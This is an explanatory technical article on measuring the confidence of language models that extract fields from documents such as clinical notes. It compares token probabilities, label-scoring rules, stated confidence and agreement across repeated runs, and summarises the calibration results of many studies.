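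In extraction, the natural choice is to compute confidence from the tokens of the extracted value, but their probabilities can miss an error elsewhere in the entry. Suppose a model processes the line from the clinical note again, "Denies chest pain; father had a heart attack at 52", and records the condition as "heart attack" and the person as "patient". The words "heart attack" are in the note, so the model copies them with a probability near 1. The mistake is in the token "patient", and a confidence score for the condition alone would not reflect it. A developer who wants one score for the whole entry has to include the tokens for the person too.

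### What the figure measures

Whatever the rule, the figure reflects how likely the model was to write this wording, given the prompt and what it had already written. That can be far from the probability that the value is correct.

A model can assign high probability to a wrong value because the text in its prompt is wrong. If scanning software misreads "25 mg" as "75 mg", a model that copies "75" faithfully will do so with high probability. *Beyond Logprobs* gives this as the main reason token probabilities failed on scanned invoices, where many errors came from unreadable source material, which the model had no way to detect.

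Each probability is also conditional on the earlier output. Suppose the model assigns a heart attack to the patient with a probability of 0.55, and then fills in the patient's age at the time as 52 with a probability of 0.99. The age looks almost certain only because the model has already attributed the heart attack to the patient. The probability of writing both is 0.55 × 0.99, or about 0.54, which is a much better guide to whether the age belongs in the patient's record.

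The same thing can happen when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the reasoning has usually left only one plausible continuation by the time the model reaches the answer. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that token probabilities were informative when the model only had to retrieve a fact, but unreliable when the answer depended on several linked steps.

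Synonyms such as "heart attack" and "MI" lower the confidence figure because they split the probability of a single fact. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, using "computer" and "PC" as an example. They showed that it can also make a model choose the wrong option if the right one loses too much probability to other wordings.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that counting different wordings of an answer together cannot change the model's top choice if the other strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. Suppose a model gives "present" a probability of 0.55, "absent" 0.20 and all other strings 0.25 together. Even if every one of those strings meant "absent", its total would be only 0.45, so "present" would still rank first. The model's confidence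 is still uncertain, because the total for "present" could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.80. In extraction, telling the model to copy the exact words of the note should reduce the problem, because the note usually contains only one of the possible wordings.

### Models that return no probabilities

Many developers can't use any of these methods because their model's interface doesn't return token probabilities. As of late 2026, several leading commercial models have this limitation.

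OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, unless they have switched reasoning off. Developers can do this with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore return no log-probabilities. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reported that both of those older models returned an empty list of log-probabilities when the developer required the output to follow a fixed schema, as many people do for extraction.

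In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked why these models returned no log-probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did, and was told that the omission was intended and applied to all 3.X models. The thread does not cover Gemini 4. Anthropic's interface for software written to work with OpenAI's models always leaves the log-probability field empty, according to the Chinese edition of its compatibility guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*.

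With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, a hospital can read every token probability by running the model on its own computers. Some hosting companies also return probabilities. DeepInfra, for example, returns the log-probability of each token and of up to 20 alternatives at each position. In the drug example, the alternatives would show whether the remaining 0.40 of the probability went to hydroxyzine or was spread across harmless spelling variants.

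### Label scoring

When a field has only a few permitted values, a developer can compare the probabilities of all of them. The program attaches each label to the prompt in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of the label's tokens. For a label ℓ with *T* tokens *w*₁ to *w*_T, the total is

*S*(ℓ) = Σₜ log *p*(*w*ₜ | prompt, *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

A softmax over the labels then turns the totals into confidence scores that add up to 1:

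confidence(ℓ) = exp(*S*(ℓ)) / Σₖ exp(*S*(*k*))

This method, called summed scoring, tends to give lower totals to labels with more tokens. Many developers therefore divide each total by *T*, the number of tokens in the label, before the softmax, which gives mean-token scoring.

The two rules can pick the same label with very different confidence. Suppose a model has to label a sentence from a medical abstract as "RESULTS", which has three tokens, or "CONCLUSIONS", which has five, and that the token log-probabilities sum to −1.2 and −3.0. Summed scoring gives "RESULTS" a confidence of 0.86. Dividing each sum by the label's number of tokens gives −0.4 and −0.6, and the confidence in "RESULTS" falls to 0.55.

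Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, found that this choice can decide which of two models looks better calibrated. They gave 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts to models with 7 billion parameters, which had to choose among five labels: background, objective, methods, results and conclusions. The main comparison was between Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general model tuned to follow instructions, and BioMistral, a relative with extra training on biomedical articles. Each ran with two prompts and at three levels of numerical precision, which gave six ECE values per model under each rule:

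| Model | Summed scoring | Mean-token scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.196–0.270 | 0.022–0.172 |
| BioMistral | 0.063–0.117 | 0.253–0.329 |

BioMistral was better calibrated than Mistral-7B-Instruct in all six comparisons with summed scoring, but worse in all six with mean-token scoring. Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points for either model. The ranking by Brier score also reversed, so the choice of bins in ECE can't explain the reversal.

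The most likely explanation is that mean-token scoring flattens the probabilities. The labels have three to five tokens, so it divides each label's summed score by three to five. Rasmussen and Qin also calculated the single divisor that best fitted each model's summed scores, a method known as temperature scaling. For Mistral-7B-Instruct it was between 2.2 and 4.6, so dividing by three to five happens to be roughly right. For BioMistral it was only 1.25 to 1.67, so dividing by three to five is too much and probably leaves the model underconfident.

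Rasmussen and Qin say that they didn't test this. They fitted the divisors on only 200 examples and only under summed scoring, so the reversal might shrink or disappear if each rule had its own correction. They also note that they chose the two prompts with the help of test examples, ran Mistral-7B-Instruct without the chat format it was trained on, studied only one task, and gave no confidence intervals for ECE. The two models also differ in several aspects of their training, so the results can't show what biomedical training does to calibration.

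The reversal is still a good reason to distrust any calibration ranking reported without its scoring rule. Summed scoring is the better default because it gives the model's probabilities for the five label texts, assuming that it writes one of them. Mean-token scores are not label probabilities, and if they happen to be well calibrated for one set of labels, renaming a label could change that.

Giving every label a one-letter code would remove the difference in length. Rasmussen and Qin tried this with BioMistral and the letters A to E, but in five of the nine usable runs, the model chose the same letter for every sentence. When they used full-word labels, the longest one, "CONCLUSIONS", had the lowest F1 for every model and prompt they broke down by class. A penalty on long labels would produce that pattern, but conclusions may simply be harder to recognize.

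### Forced choice among permitted labels

Software can force a model to write a permitted label by blocking every other token. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the software scales them up. If *p*(ℓ) is the original probability of a one-token label, the new one is

*P*(ℓ) = *p*(ℓ) / Σₖ *p*(*k*)

where the sum runs over the permitted labels only. This step is renormalization, and the softmax in label scoring does the same thing.

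Suppose a model reads "Denies chest pain" and has to label the pain "present" or "absent". Without restrictions, it would write "denied" with a probability of 0.30, "present" with 0.09, "absent" with 0.01, and other words with the remaining 0.60. Renormalizing over the two allowed labels gives "present" a confidence of 0.09/0.10, or 0.90, even though the model would have written this wrong answer only 9% of the time. If the software counted "denied" as "absent", the totals would be 0.31 for "absent" and 0.09 for "present", and the answer would be "absent" with a confidence of 0.78.

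Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) argue in *The Silent Vote* that this loss of synonyms is a major cause of overconfidence when language models classify text. To correct this, they take the 50 most likely tokens before any are blocked and compare each token's vector with each label's vector. A token that is similar enough to a label adds to that label's score in proportion to the token's probability and similarity.

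They tested it on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, many of which overlap. For Qwen-3-1.7B, ECE fell from 0.574 to 0.069 on this dataset, and from 0.482 to 0.108 on online comments that human raters had scored for toxicity. The result depends on how similar a token must be to count. In one of the study's checks, ECE rose from about 0.11 to 0.18 when the similarity threshold went from 0.80 to 0.85.

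Badhe and colleagues tested only two small models, with 1.7 and 3.8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. The labels also remained poor. On GoEmotions, Qwen's F1 rose only from 0.229 to 0.267, so the gain in calibration came mostly from lower confidence in labels that were often wrong. Clinical labels could be harder for the method, because words with opposite meanings, such as "present" and "absent", appear in similar contexts and often have similar vectors.

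Renormalization does little harm when the blocked tokens have nothing to do with the answer. If most of the blocked probability was on "The" or "Answer", because the model was about to write a full sentence, the ratio between "present" and "absent" may still be a fair summary of the evidence. Developers can check how much probability the permitted labels had before renormalization. In the chest pain example they had only 0.10, a sign that the renormalized confidence may be unreliable.

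*Native Association* avoids renormalized scores. It generates its output under format restrictions, then passes the finished text through the model without those restrictions and takes the original probabilities. This second pass takes about 150 milliseconds, roughly a tenth of the time it takes to generate the output. The probabilities can still be too low when the model has several ways to express the same answer.

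### Does instruction tuning cause overconfidence?

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then tune it on examples of instructions with good answers, and often on human ratings of its replies. Early work, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, found that base models were fairly well calibrated and that tuning worsened their calibration. This finding became the standard explanation for overconfidence in language models.

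Studies of multiple-choice questions have mostly confirmed this. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, using the probabilities of the letters A to D. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also raised ECE by an average of 0.131. Putting the question in the chat format added another 0.027. The increase in ECE ranged from 0.02 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.32 for the smallest Gemma 3.

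*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found even larger increases on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. For Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.48 while accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* reports that many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option for every question, so their confidence barely varies. Mistral models were an exception.

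Researchers have proposed several causes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards developers for training models to guess. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) suggests that tuning makes a model's internal representations less varied. In that study, label smoothing, which trains the model to give each target token a probability slightly below 100%, lowered ECE for every combination of model and tuning data, with little loss of accuracy. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) had earlier found overconfidence on MMLU after tuning on each of several datasets. These results suggest that the way developers usually tune models is at least partly responsible for the overconfidence, and that they could tune them differently.

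A study closer to extraction found that tuning had no consistent effect on ECE. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) had models sort 500 requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories, such as setting an alarm. The models wrote the category as free text, and the product of the token probabilities served as confidence. Across eight pairs of base and tuned models, ECE was higher after tuning in five and lower in three. The average was 0.209 before tuning and 0.211 after.

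Three of those pairs also appear in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, and two of them moved in opposite directions in the two studies:

| Model | ECE on MMLU-Pro, base → tuned | ECE on voice requests, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.06 → 0.33 | 0.098 → 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.04 → 0.47 | 0.220 → 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 → 0.45 | 0.173 → 0.066 |

The effect of tuning therefore depends heavily on the task and on how evaluators calculate confidence. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so a base model has few ways to phrase it. When the model writes out a category in its own words, it may spread its probability over many wordings and formats, which lowers the product of the token probabilities for any one answer. Tuning teaches the model to reply with only the category, so it could raise confidence that was too low.

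The figures for Llama-3.1-8B, the third pair that improved, offer some support for this. The base model was right on 68.8% of requests and had an ECE of 0.396. At that accuracy, a model that was always 100% confident would be overconfident by only 0.312, so at least 0.084 of the ECE must come from underconfidence. The tuned version was right on 64.2% of requests and had an ECE of 0.329, which could be overconfidence alone. Its lower ECE is therefore no evidence that tuning made the model less overconfident.

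Ganesh and colleagues don't report the direction of the errors, and they warn that their confidence measure is sensitive to label length. With 500 requests, some of the changes could also be due to chance, such as the rise from 0.157 to 0.179 for Llama-3.2-1B. The study does show that it is unsafe to assume that any particular tuned extraction system is overconfident. Choosing a base model for its confidence scores would also tend to mean lower accuracy, since tuning raised average accuracy over eight datasets by 1.2 to 9.5 percentage points in all six pairs that the study could fairly compare.

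## Confidence the model states

A developer who can't get token probabilities can ask the model to write a number or phrase beside its answer to show how confident it is. Researchers call this stated or verbalized confidence. It works with any model and adds only a few tokens to the output. However, the model generates this figure as text, just as it generates the answer. A stated confidence of "0.95" isn't calculated from the model's token probabilities, and nothing guarantees that answers with that score are right 95% of the time.

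### Ways to ask

Take the line from the clinical note again. A prompt for one field might read:

> Read the note and say who had the heart attack. Give the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that your answer is right. Reply only in JSON with the keys "person" and "probability".
>
> Note: Denies chest pain; father had a heart attack at 52.

A model might return:

`{"person": "father", "probability": 0.95}`

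For a whole form, the developer adds a probability beside every field. There are other ways to ask, and Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared several of them. Applied to the same field, they would look like this:

| Format | What the model writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One number | a value and its probability | father, 0.95 |
| Several guesses | the best few values, each with a probability | father, 0.90; patient, 0.07 |
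| Words | a value and a phrase from a fixed list | father, "almost certain" |
| Second call | a value, then a probability in reply to a follow-up request | father; then 0.90 |

Tian and colleagues tested the formats on general trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). These are the ECE values for ChatGPT:

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
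|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Words, with values from a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Words, with values from measured accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |
| Second call, one guess | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |

Asking for four guesses helped on all three datasets, most on SciQ. Tian and colleagues took the idea from a finding in psychology that people are less overconfident if they consider alternatives first. In the example, the prompt would make the model write "patient" as an alternative to "father" before it gave a probability.

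When a model states its confidence in words, phrases such as "almost certain" have to be converted to probabilities. Tian and colleagues first used the numbers that 123 people had assigned to such phrases in a survey. Replacing those numbers with ChatGPT's actual accuracy for each phrase on a separate set of questions more than halved the ECE on SciQ and TruthfulQA. When the model gave only one guess, asking for its confidence in a second call produced worse calibration than asking for the answer and confidence together. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't improve calibration either.

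### High, round and repeated scores

The confidence scores that models state are usually high, round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100* (earlier titled *Rescaling confidence*), Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its scores.

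Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 to 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were correct. If it did the same in extraction, a hospital that used the strictest possible threshold, a confidence of 100, would still accept about two thirds of the extracted values, and about one in five of those would be wrong.

A model can also give every field in a record the same confidence score. Suppose it extracts a drug, its dose, its route and its start date, and scores each 0.95, although the note gives two conflicting doses. A reviewer cannot tell from these scores that the dose needs checking. The model may be copying its earlier scores, because each one becomes part of the text from which it generates the next.

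There is little direct evidence that models copy confidence scores from one field to another within a record. The closest evidence is in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of 9 out of 10 to 84% of its separate answers about radiology reports. At that rate, four fields scored independently would all get a 9 about half the time. A developer who suspects copying can request each field separately and see whether the scores vary more.

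### Dependence on scale and wording

Dai and Wang also changed the confidence scale. They used meta-d′ to measure how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, with higher values meaning better separation. A scale from 0 to 20 worked best for all seven models in this test, and a scale from 0 to 5 worked worst. The gain over the usual 0 to 100 scale was small, from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.42 to 1.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

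Unusual scales did more harm. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models kept writing numbers near the top, and GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell to 1.38. When it ran from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's scores were still multiples of five, although only a fifth of the whole numbers in that range are. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's scores were well outside the range. These results suggest that the scores depend partly on which numbers are common in text, as well as on how likely the answer is to be right.

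The confidence a model states also depends on how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open-weight models answers to quiz questions and had them write only the probability that each answer was correct. The questions came from TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer. When the standard form differed from the first alternative listed, the models gave the standard form 0.152 more confidence on average, although both were correct. A model could likewise give "myocardial infarction" a higher score than "MI" for the same fact.

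The same experiment suggests that asking a model to rate an answer in a second call does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The models gave correct answers only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong answers from another model. Both answers got the same score in 46% of the pairs, and the wrong one scored higher in 22%. When a model had originally answered a question incorrectly, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the right one.

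Answers taken from unrelated questions got low confidence scores, averaging 0.183. A second call to check an extracted value might therefore catch a date in a drug field but miss an incorrect drug name. This check could work better in extraction than in a quiz because the model can compare the value with the note.

### Protocol sensitivity

Kim and Kang's main experiment tested whether comparisons of stated confidence with token probabilities depend on how researchers measure them. Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered four sets of short questions, for 20 combinations of model and question set. Kim and Kang kept each answer's wording, stated confidence and correctness judgment fixed while varying the other measurement choices, especially the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probabilities.

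In the original prompt, the models had to give a guess and the probability that it was right. Kim and Kang read the probabilities of the same answers there and in two simpler contexts, using the geometric mean of the tokens each time. The averages over the 20 combinations were:

| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token, after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
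| Token, after the question with "Answer:" opening the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token, in the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had a better AUROC than token probabilities after the bare question but a worse one in the original prompt. The AUROC gap changed by an average of 0.189 between the two contexts, more than its average size of 0.145 after the bare question. The ECE gap changed by 0.287, compared with an average size of 0.304. Under each measure, the kind of confidence that scored better changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only those where the confidence intervals excluded zero in both contexts.

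Token probabilities had nearly identical ECE values with the two prompts, 0.309 and 0.308, but the errors ran in opposite directions. The scores averaged 0.149 after the bare question, where they were mostly too low, and 0.732 in the original prompt, where they were too high in all 20 combinations. Models often answer a bare question with a full sentence, which likely explains why the short answer had a low probability there. Consistent with this, most of the AUROC shift appeared as soon as Kim and Kang added an instruction to reply with only a short guess.

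Other choices had smaller effects, some of them in only one context. Switching from a lenient matching rule to an exact one changed the ECE gap by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 in the original prompt. Using only the first token's probability changed it by 0.054 and 0.060, respectively. Different ways of calculating ECE changed it by at most 0.027 on average.

The shift also appeared on a scale from 0 to 100 and in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller for most models when they chose a letter from a list of options, and which score had the higher AUROC never changed in that test. One reason is that even the simplest prompt there told the model to reply with a letter. Comparisons on fields with a few permitted labels may therefore be more stable than comparisons on free text.

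For extraction, the natural context for measuring confidence is the prompt that produced the value, because any token probabilities an interface returns come from that prompt. In that context, Kim and Kang found that token probabilities did better on average than stated confidence by both ECE and AUROC. However, they tested only short quiz answers, and their main models were small.

### Medical question answering

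Much of the medical evidence on stated confidence comes from exam questions, which test medical knowledge. In an extraction task, the model is given the text that contains the answer, so the error rates in these studies don't carry over to filling in fields from a note. The studies can still show whether stated confidence tends to separate right answers from wrong ones in medicine.

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave nine models about 2,500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. (The article gives the number as both 2,487 and 2,522.) For each question, the models chose the letter of an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers compared that rating with the token probability of the letter.

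For every model, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o, while the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for the same two models. For Llama 3.1-70B, the study's best threshold on stated confidence let through 72% of the wrong answers. The best threshold on token probability let through 9.6% of them, but it also cut the share of right answers that passed from 90% to 66%. The token probabilities were still too high. With Gemma 2-9B, the best threshold rounded to 100%, but only 78% of the answers above it were correct.

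*Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) found similarly weak separation between correct and incorrect answers in 48 models tested on 300 board-style questions. The models' average confidence ranged from about 8 to 9.6 out of 10, and the best AUROC was 0.626. In the six models analyzed by question difficulty, accuracy fell on the questions that human test-takers found harder, but confidence stayed about the same. The models received only the text, although 138 of the questions came with images.

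*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested twelve models on 1,965 questions, made up of 655 originals from five specialties and two GPT-4 rephrasings of each. The models had to divide 100% among four answer options. Their average confidence on right and wrong answers differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, although the difference calculated from the study's table is 5.9 for Llama-3-70B. Four models were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

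Omar's results also show that models can be underconfident. GPT-4o had an average confidence of 63% and an accuracy of 74%. The format may be responsible, because models had to divide 100% among four options and couldn't raise one score without lowering others. Weaker models were still badly overconfident. Qwen2-7B had an average confidence of about 76% and an accuracy of 46%.

Newer models are more accurate, but that hasn't always made their stated confidence better. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, which uses Indian medical exams. The questions covered 20 specialties, with 100 from each. A second call then asked for a score from 0 to 100:

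| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if every score were 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |

Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the ECE each model would have had with full confidence in every answer. For Gemini 2.5 this is 0.096, almost the same as its actual ECE of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE, but its lead over GPT-5 is too small to mean much. Boie and colleagues calculated ECE separately for each specialty and averaged the results, and 100 questions are few enough for chance to inflate ECE noticeably. Their prompt was also confusing, because it asked for the answer's "uncertainty"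 on a scale where 100 meant "definitely certain".

### Missing information and supplied reports

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated confidence falls when clinical information is missing. Five models answered 500 MedMCQA questions, first unchanged and then with increasingly strong warnings that the information might be incomplete. The warnings barely changed the models' stated confidence. GPT-4o's average fell from 0.909 to 0.895, and GPT-5's from 0.809 to 0.798.

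This is weak evidence of a failure, although Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat it as one. They removed nothing from the questions, and accuracy stayed about the same. GPT-5 was right on 82.8% of the normal questions, so its stated confidence was already slightly too low. If the warnings had lowered it much further, its calibration would have been worse.

A harder version of the test replaced the correct option with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19.2% of the time and GPT-4o 38.2%. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 0.691, but it gave a wrong answer with a confidence above 0.8 on 18.6% of the questions. Mistral-7B did so on 76.0% of the questions, and its average confidence was 0.998.

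This test is also flawed because "insufficient information" was often an inaccurate reply. The questions still contained all their clinical information and lacked only the right answer option, so "none of these" would have been accurate. The closest situation in extraction is a form that doesn't offer the correct value. The experiment provides little evidence about notes that never mention the value.

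The study by Shin and colleagues comes closer to extraction because the models were given a report, but they had to explain it to a patient in free text rather than extract information from it. It used 200 radiology reports and 2,000 simulated patient questions. Three models answered each question with and without details such as the patient's age and insurance, for a total of 12,000 answers. Another language model graded the answers, and radiologists checked 1,200 of the grades.

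The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the highest correlation between confidence and answer quality was only 0.124. Correlations tend to be low when nearly all the confidence scores are the same, but the scores were also of little use for identifying errors. GPT-4o mini's answers were inadequate 16.1% of the time, both overall and when its confidence was 8 or more. Of its 113 most serious errors, 106 had a confidence of at least 8.

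### Stated confidence or token probabilities?

These results seem to contradict those of Tian and colleagues, who found that in models tuned on human feedback, stated confidence was often better calibrated than the model's probabilities. With GPT-4 on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for the model's probabilities. On SciQ, asking for four guesses lowered ECE from 0.219 to 0.056.

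The results differ partly because the two studies compared stated confidence with different measures. The commercial models that Tian and colleagues tested didn't provide token probabilities, so they sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common one. They grouped answers with the same meaning, so synonyms didn't lower the score as they do with token probabilities. Their result therefore shows that stated confidence can be better calibrated than agreement between repeated answers. Bentegeac and colleagues compared stated confidence with the token probability of a single letter.

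The studies also measured different things. The advantage Tian and colleagues found for stated confidence was mainly in calibration. They measured ranking by the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, and stated confidence and agreement often had similar scores. For ChatGPT on SciQ, the area was 0.744 with stated confidence and 0.752 with agreement. Bentegeac and colleagues found the clearest advantage for token probabilities in ranking. Both findings can be right, because a method can be better calibrated without being better at ranking.

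The results also depend on the model. Stated confidence did well for GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude 2, but its advantage was less consistent for Llama-2-70B, and for Claude 1 on SciQ it had a higher ECE than agreement did. Kim and Kang nearly repeated the 2023 test, using the same confidence prompt and three of the same question sets, but with actual token probabilities and small open-weight models. With the original prompt, token probabilities had a lower average ECE than stated confidence. No study covered here has repeated the 2023 comparison with actual token probabilities from a leading commercial model, and many such models no longer return them.

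The answer format can greatly change ECE. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked GPT-4o 4,326 short factual questions. The model's ECE was 0.450 when it answered in its own words and 0.037 when it chose from four options, but its accuracy also rose from 35% to 73%. If its average confidence had stayed the same, that rise alone would have cut its overconfidence by 38 percentage points, so the lower ECE doesn't show that the options made the model better at judging its answers.

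Extraction falls between multiple-choice and free-text formats. Assertion status resembles a multiple-choice question, while a drug name is free text that the model can usually copy from the note. For fields with short values or fixed labels, token probabilities, if available, are a better starting point than stated confidence, especially when a hospital needs to choose which values to check.

If they aren't available, stated confidence is easy to try and can still be somewhat useful. In the simulated review of cancer treatment histories described earlier, checking guided by stated confidence took about a quarter less work than random checking. Researchers have also tested stated confidence on invoice fields, on ChatGPT's extractions from 2023, and on Claude Haiku 4.5's extractions from synthetic notes. A hospital should still test it on its own labelled notes, with the exact prompt and scale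 it plans to use, because changing either can change the scores.

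## Confidence from repeated answers, the source document and internal states

Token probabilities and stated confidence both come from a single answer. A developer can learn more by running the model several times, checking the extracted value against the document, or reading the numbers the model computes internally.

### Agreement across repeated answers

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A developer can run the prompt several times, group matching answers, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. Suppose that in five runs on the line "Denies chest pain; father had a heart attack at 52", a model assigns the heart attack to the father four times and to the patient once. The extracted value is "father", with a confidence of 0.8.

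*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), which tests models on turning written requirements into logical formulas, uses the share of pairs of runs that agree. If *n*ₖ of the *n* runs give answer *k*, this is

pair agreement = Σₖ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

| Five answers | Majority share | Pair agreement |
|---|---|---|
| father × 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
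| father × 4, patient × 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| father × 3, patient × 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| father × 3, patient × 1, blank × 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Pair agreement separates the last two rows, but it doesn't estimate how often the model gives its most common answer. If a model writes "father" 80% of the time and "patient" 20%, two runs agree only 68% of the time.

With five runs, the majority share can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If the developer instead measures the share of the five that match a separately generated answer, the score can also be 0. A hospital that accepts only answers scoring above 0.9 can therefore accept only unanimous ones, and the scores don't help it choose among them. Answers can also be unanimous by chance, since a model that writes "father" 80% of the time will do so in all five runs about a third of the time. With 20 runs, this would happen only about 1% of the time, but the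 runs would cost four times as much.

Some developers turn the count into a few broad levels. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) gives a number "high" confidence if every attempt returns exactly the same value, the source clearly refers to the right group of patients, and the model didn't have to calculate or infer anything. A field can also get "high" confidence if every attempt reports that the value is missing. Confidence is "medium" if at least half of the attempts match, but not all.

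When a model lists items, agreement between repeated answers can also reveal omissions. If "heart attack" appears in three of five lists, it gets a score of 0.6 even if the first list left it out. The developer needs a rule for matching "heart attack" and "MI" as the same item, and the choice of rule affects both the confidence and the measured accuracy.

### Errors that repeat

With enough runs, the majority share approaches the total probability that the model gives to all wordings of an answer. This removes the problem of synonyms but doesn't measure the probability that the answer is correct. A model that copies a misread dose from a bad scan will probably do so in all five runs, and the wrong dose will then get a confidence of 1.

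Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated errors in answers to trivia and science questions. For each wrong answer they sampled 15 more, and they called the error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. On the science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A score based on how much the sampled answers differed in meaning detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. The low range is almost inevitable, since the samples agree on self-consistent errors by definition. Token probabilities also detected these errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63.

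How much this matters depends on how many of a model's errors are repeated across its answers. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared each claim in a model's answers with 20 other answers to the same question. Of the claims contradicted by fewer than a fifth of the answers that addressed them, people judged 5.8% false. The share was 87.6% for claims contradicted by at least four fifths. Agreement was therefore very informative, but about a quarter of all the false claims were in the first group.

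On harder questions, confidence based on agreement can be much too high. Ding (2026) analysed tests in which members of a graduate computer science course put each question to a model 50 times (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*). On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 had an average agreement of 0.89 but was right only 48% of the time. Its ECE was 0.41. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. As with the medical exam questions, these error rates don't carry over to extraction.

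Disagreement between runs is stronger evidence of an error than agreement is of a correct answer, because if a field has one right value and two runs give different ones, at least one run is wrong. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, three older models gave consistent background details about clinical studies in 76% to 91% of cases, but consistent outcome data in only 45% to 66%. A reviewer with limited time should therefore check the outcomes first.

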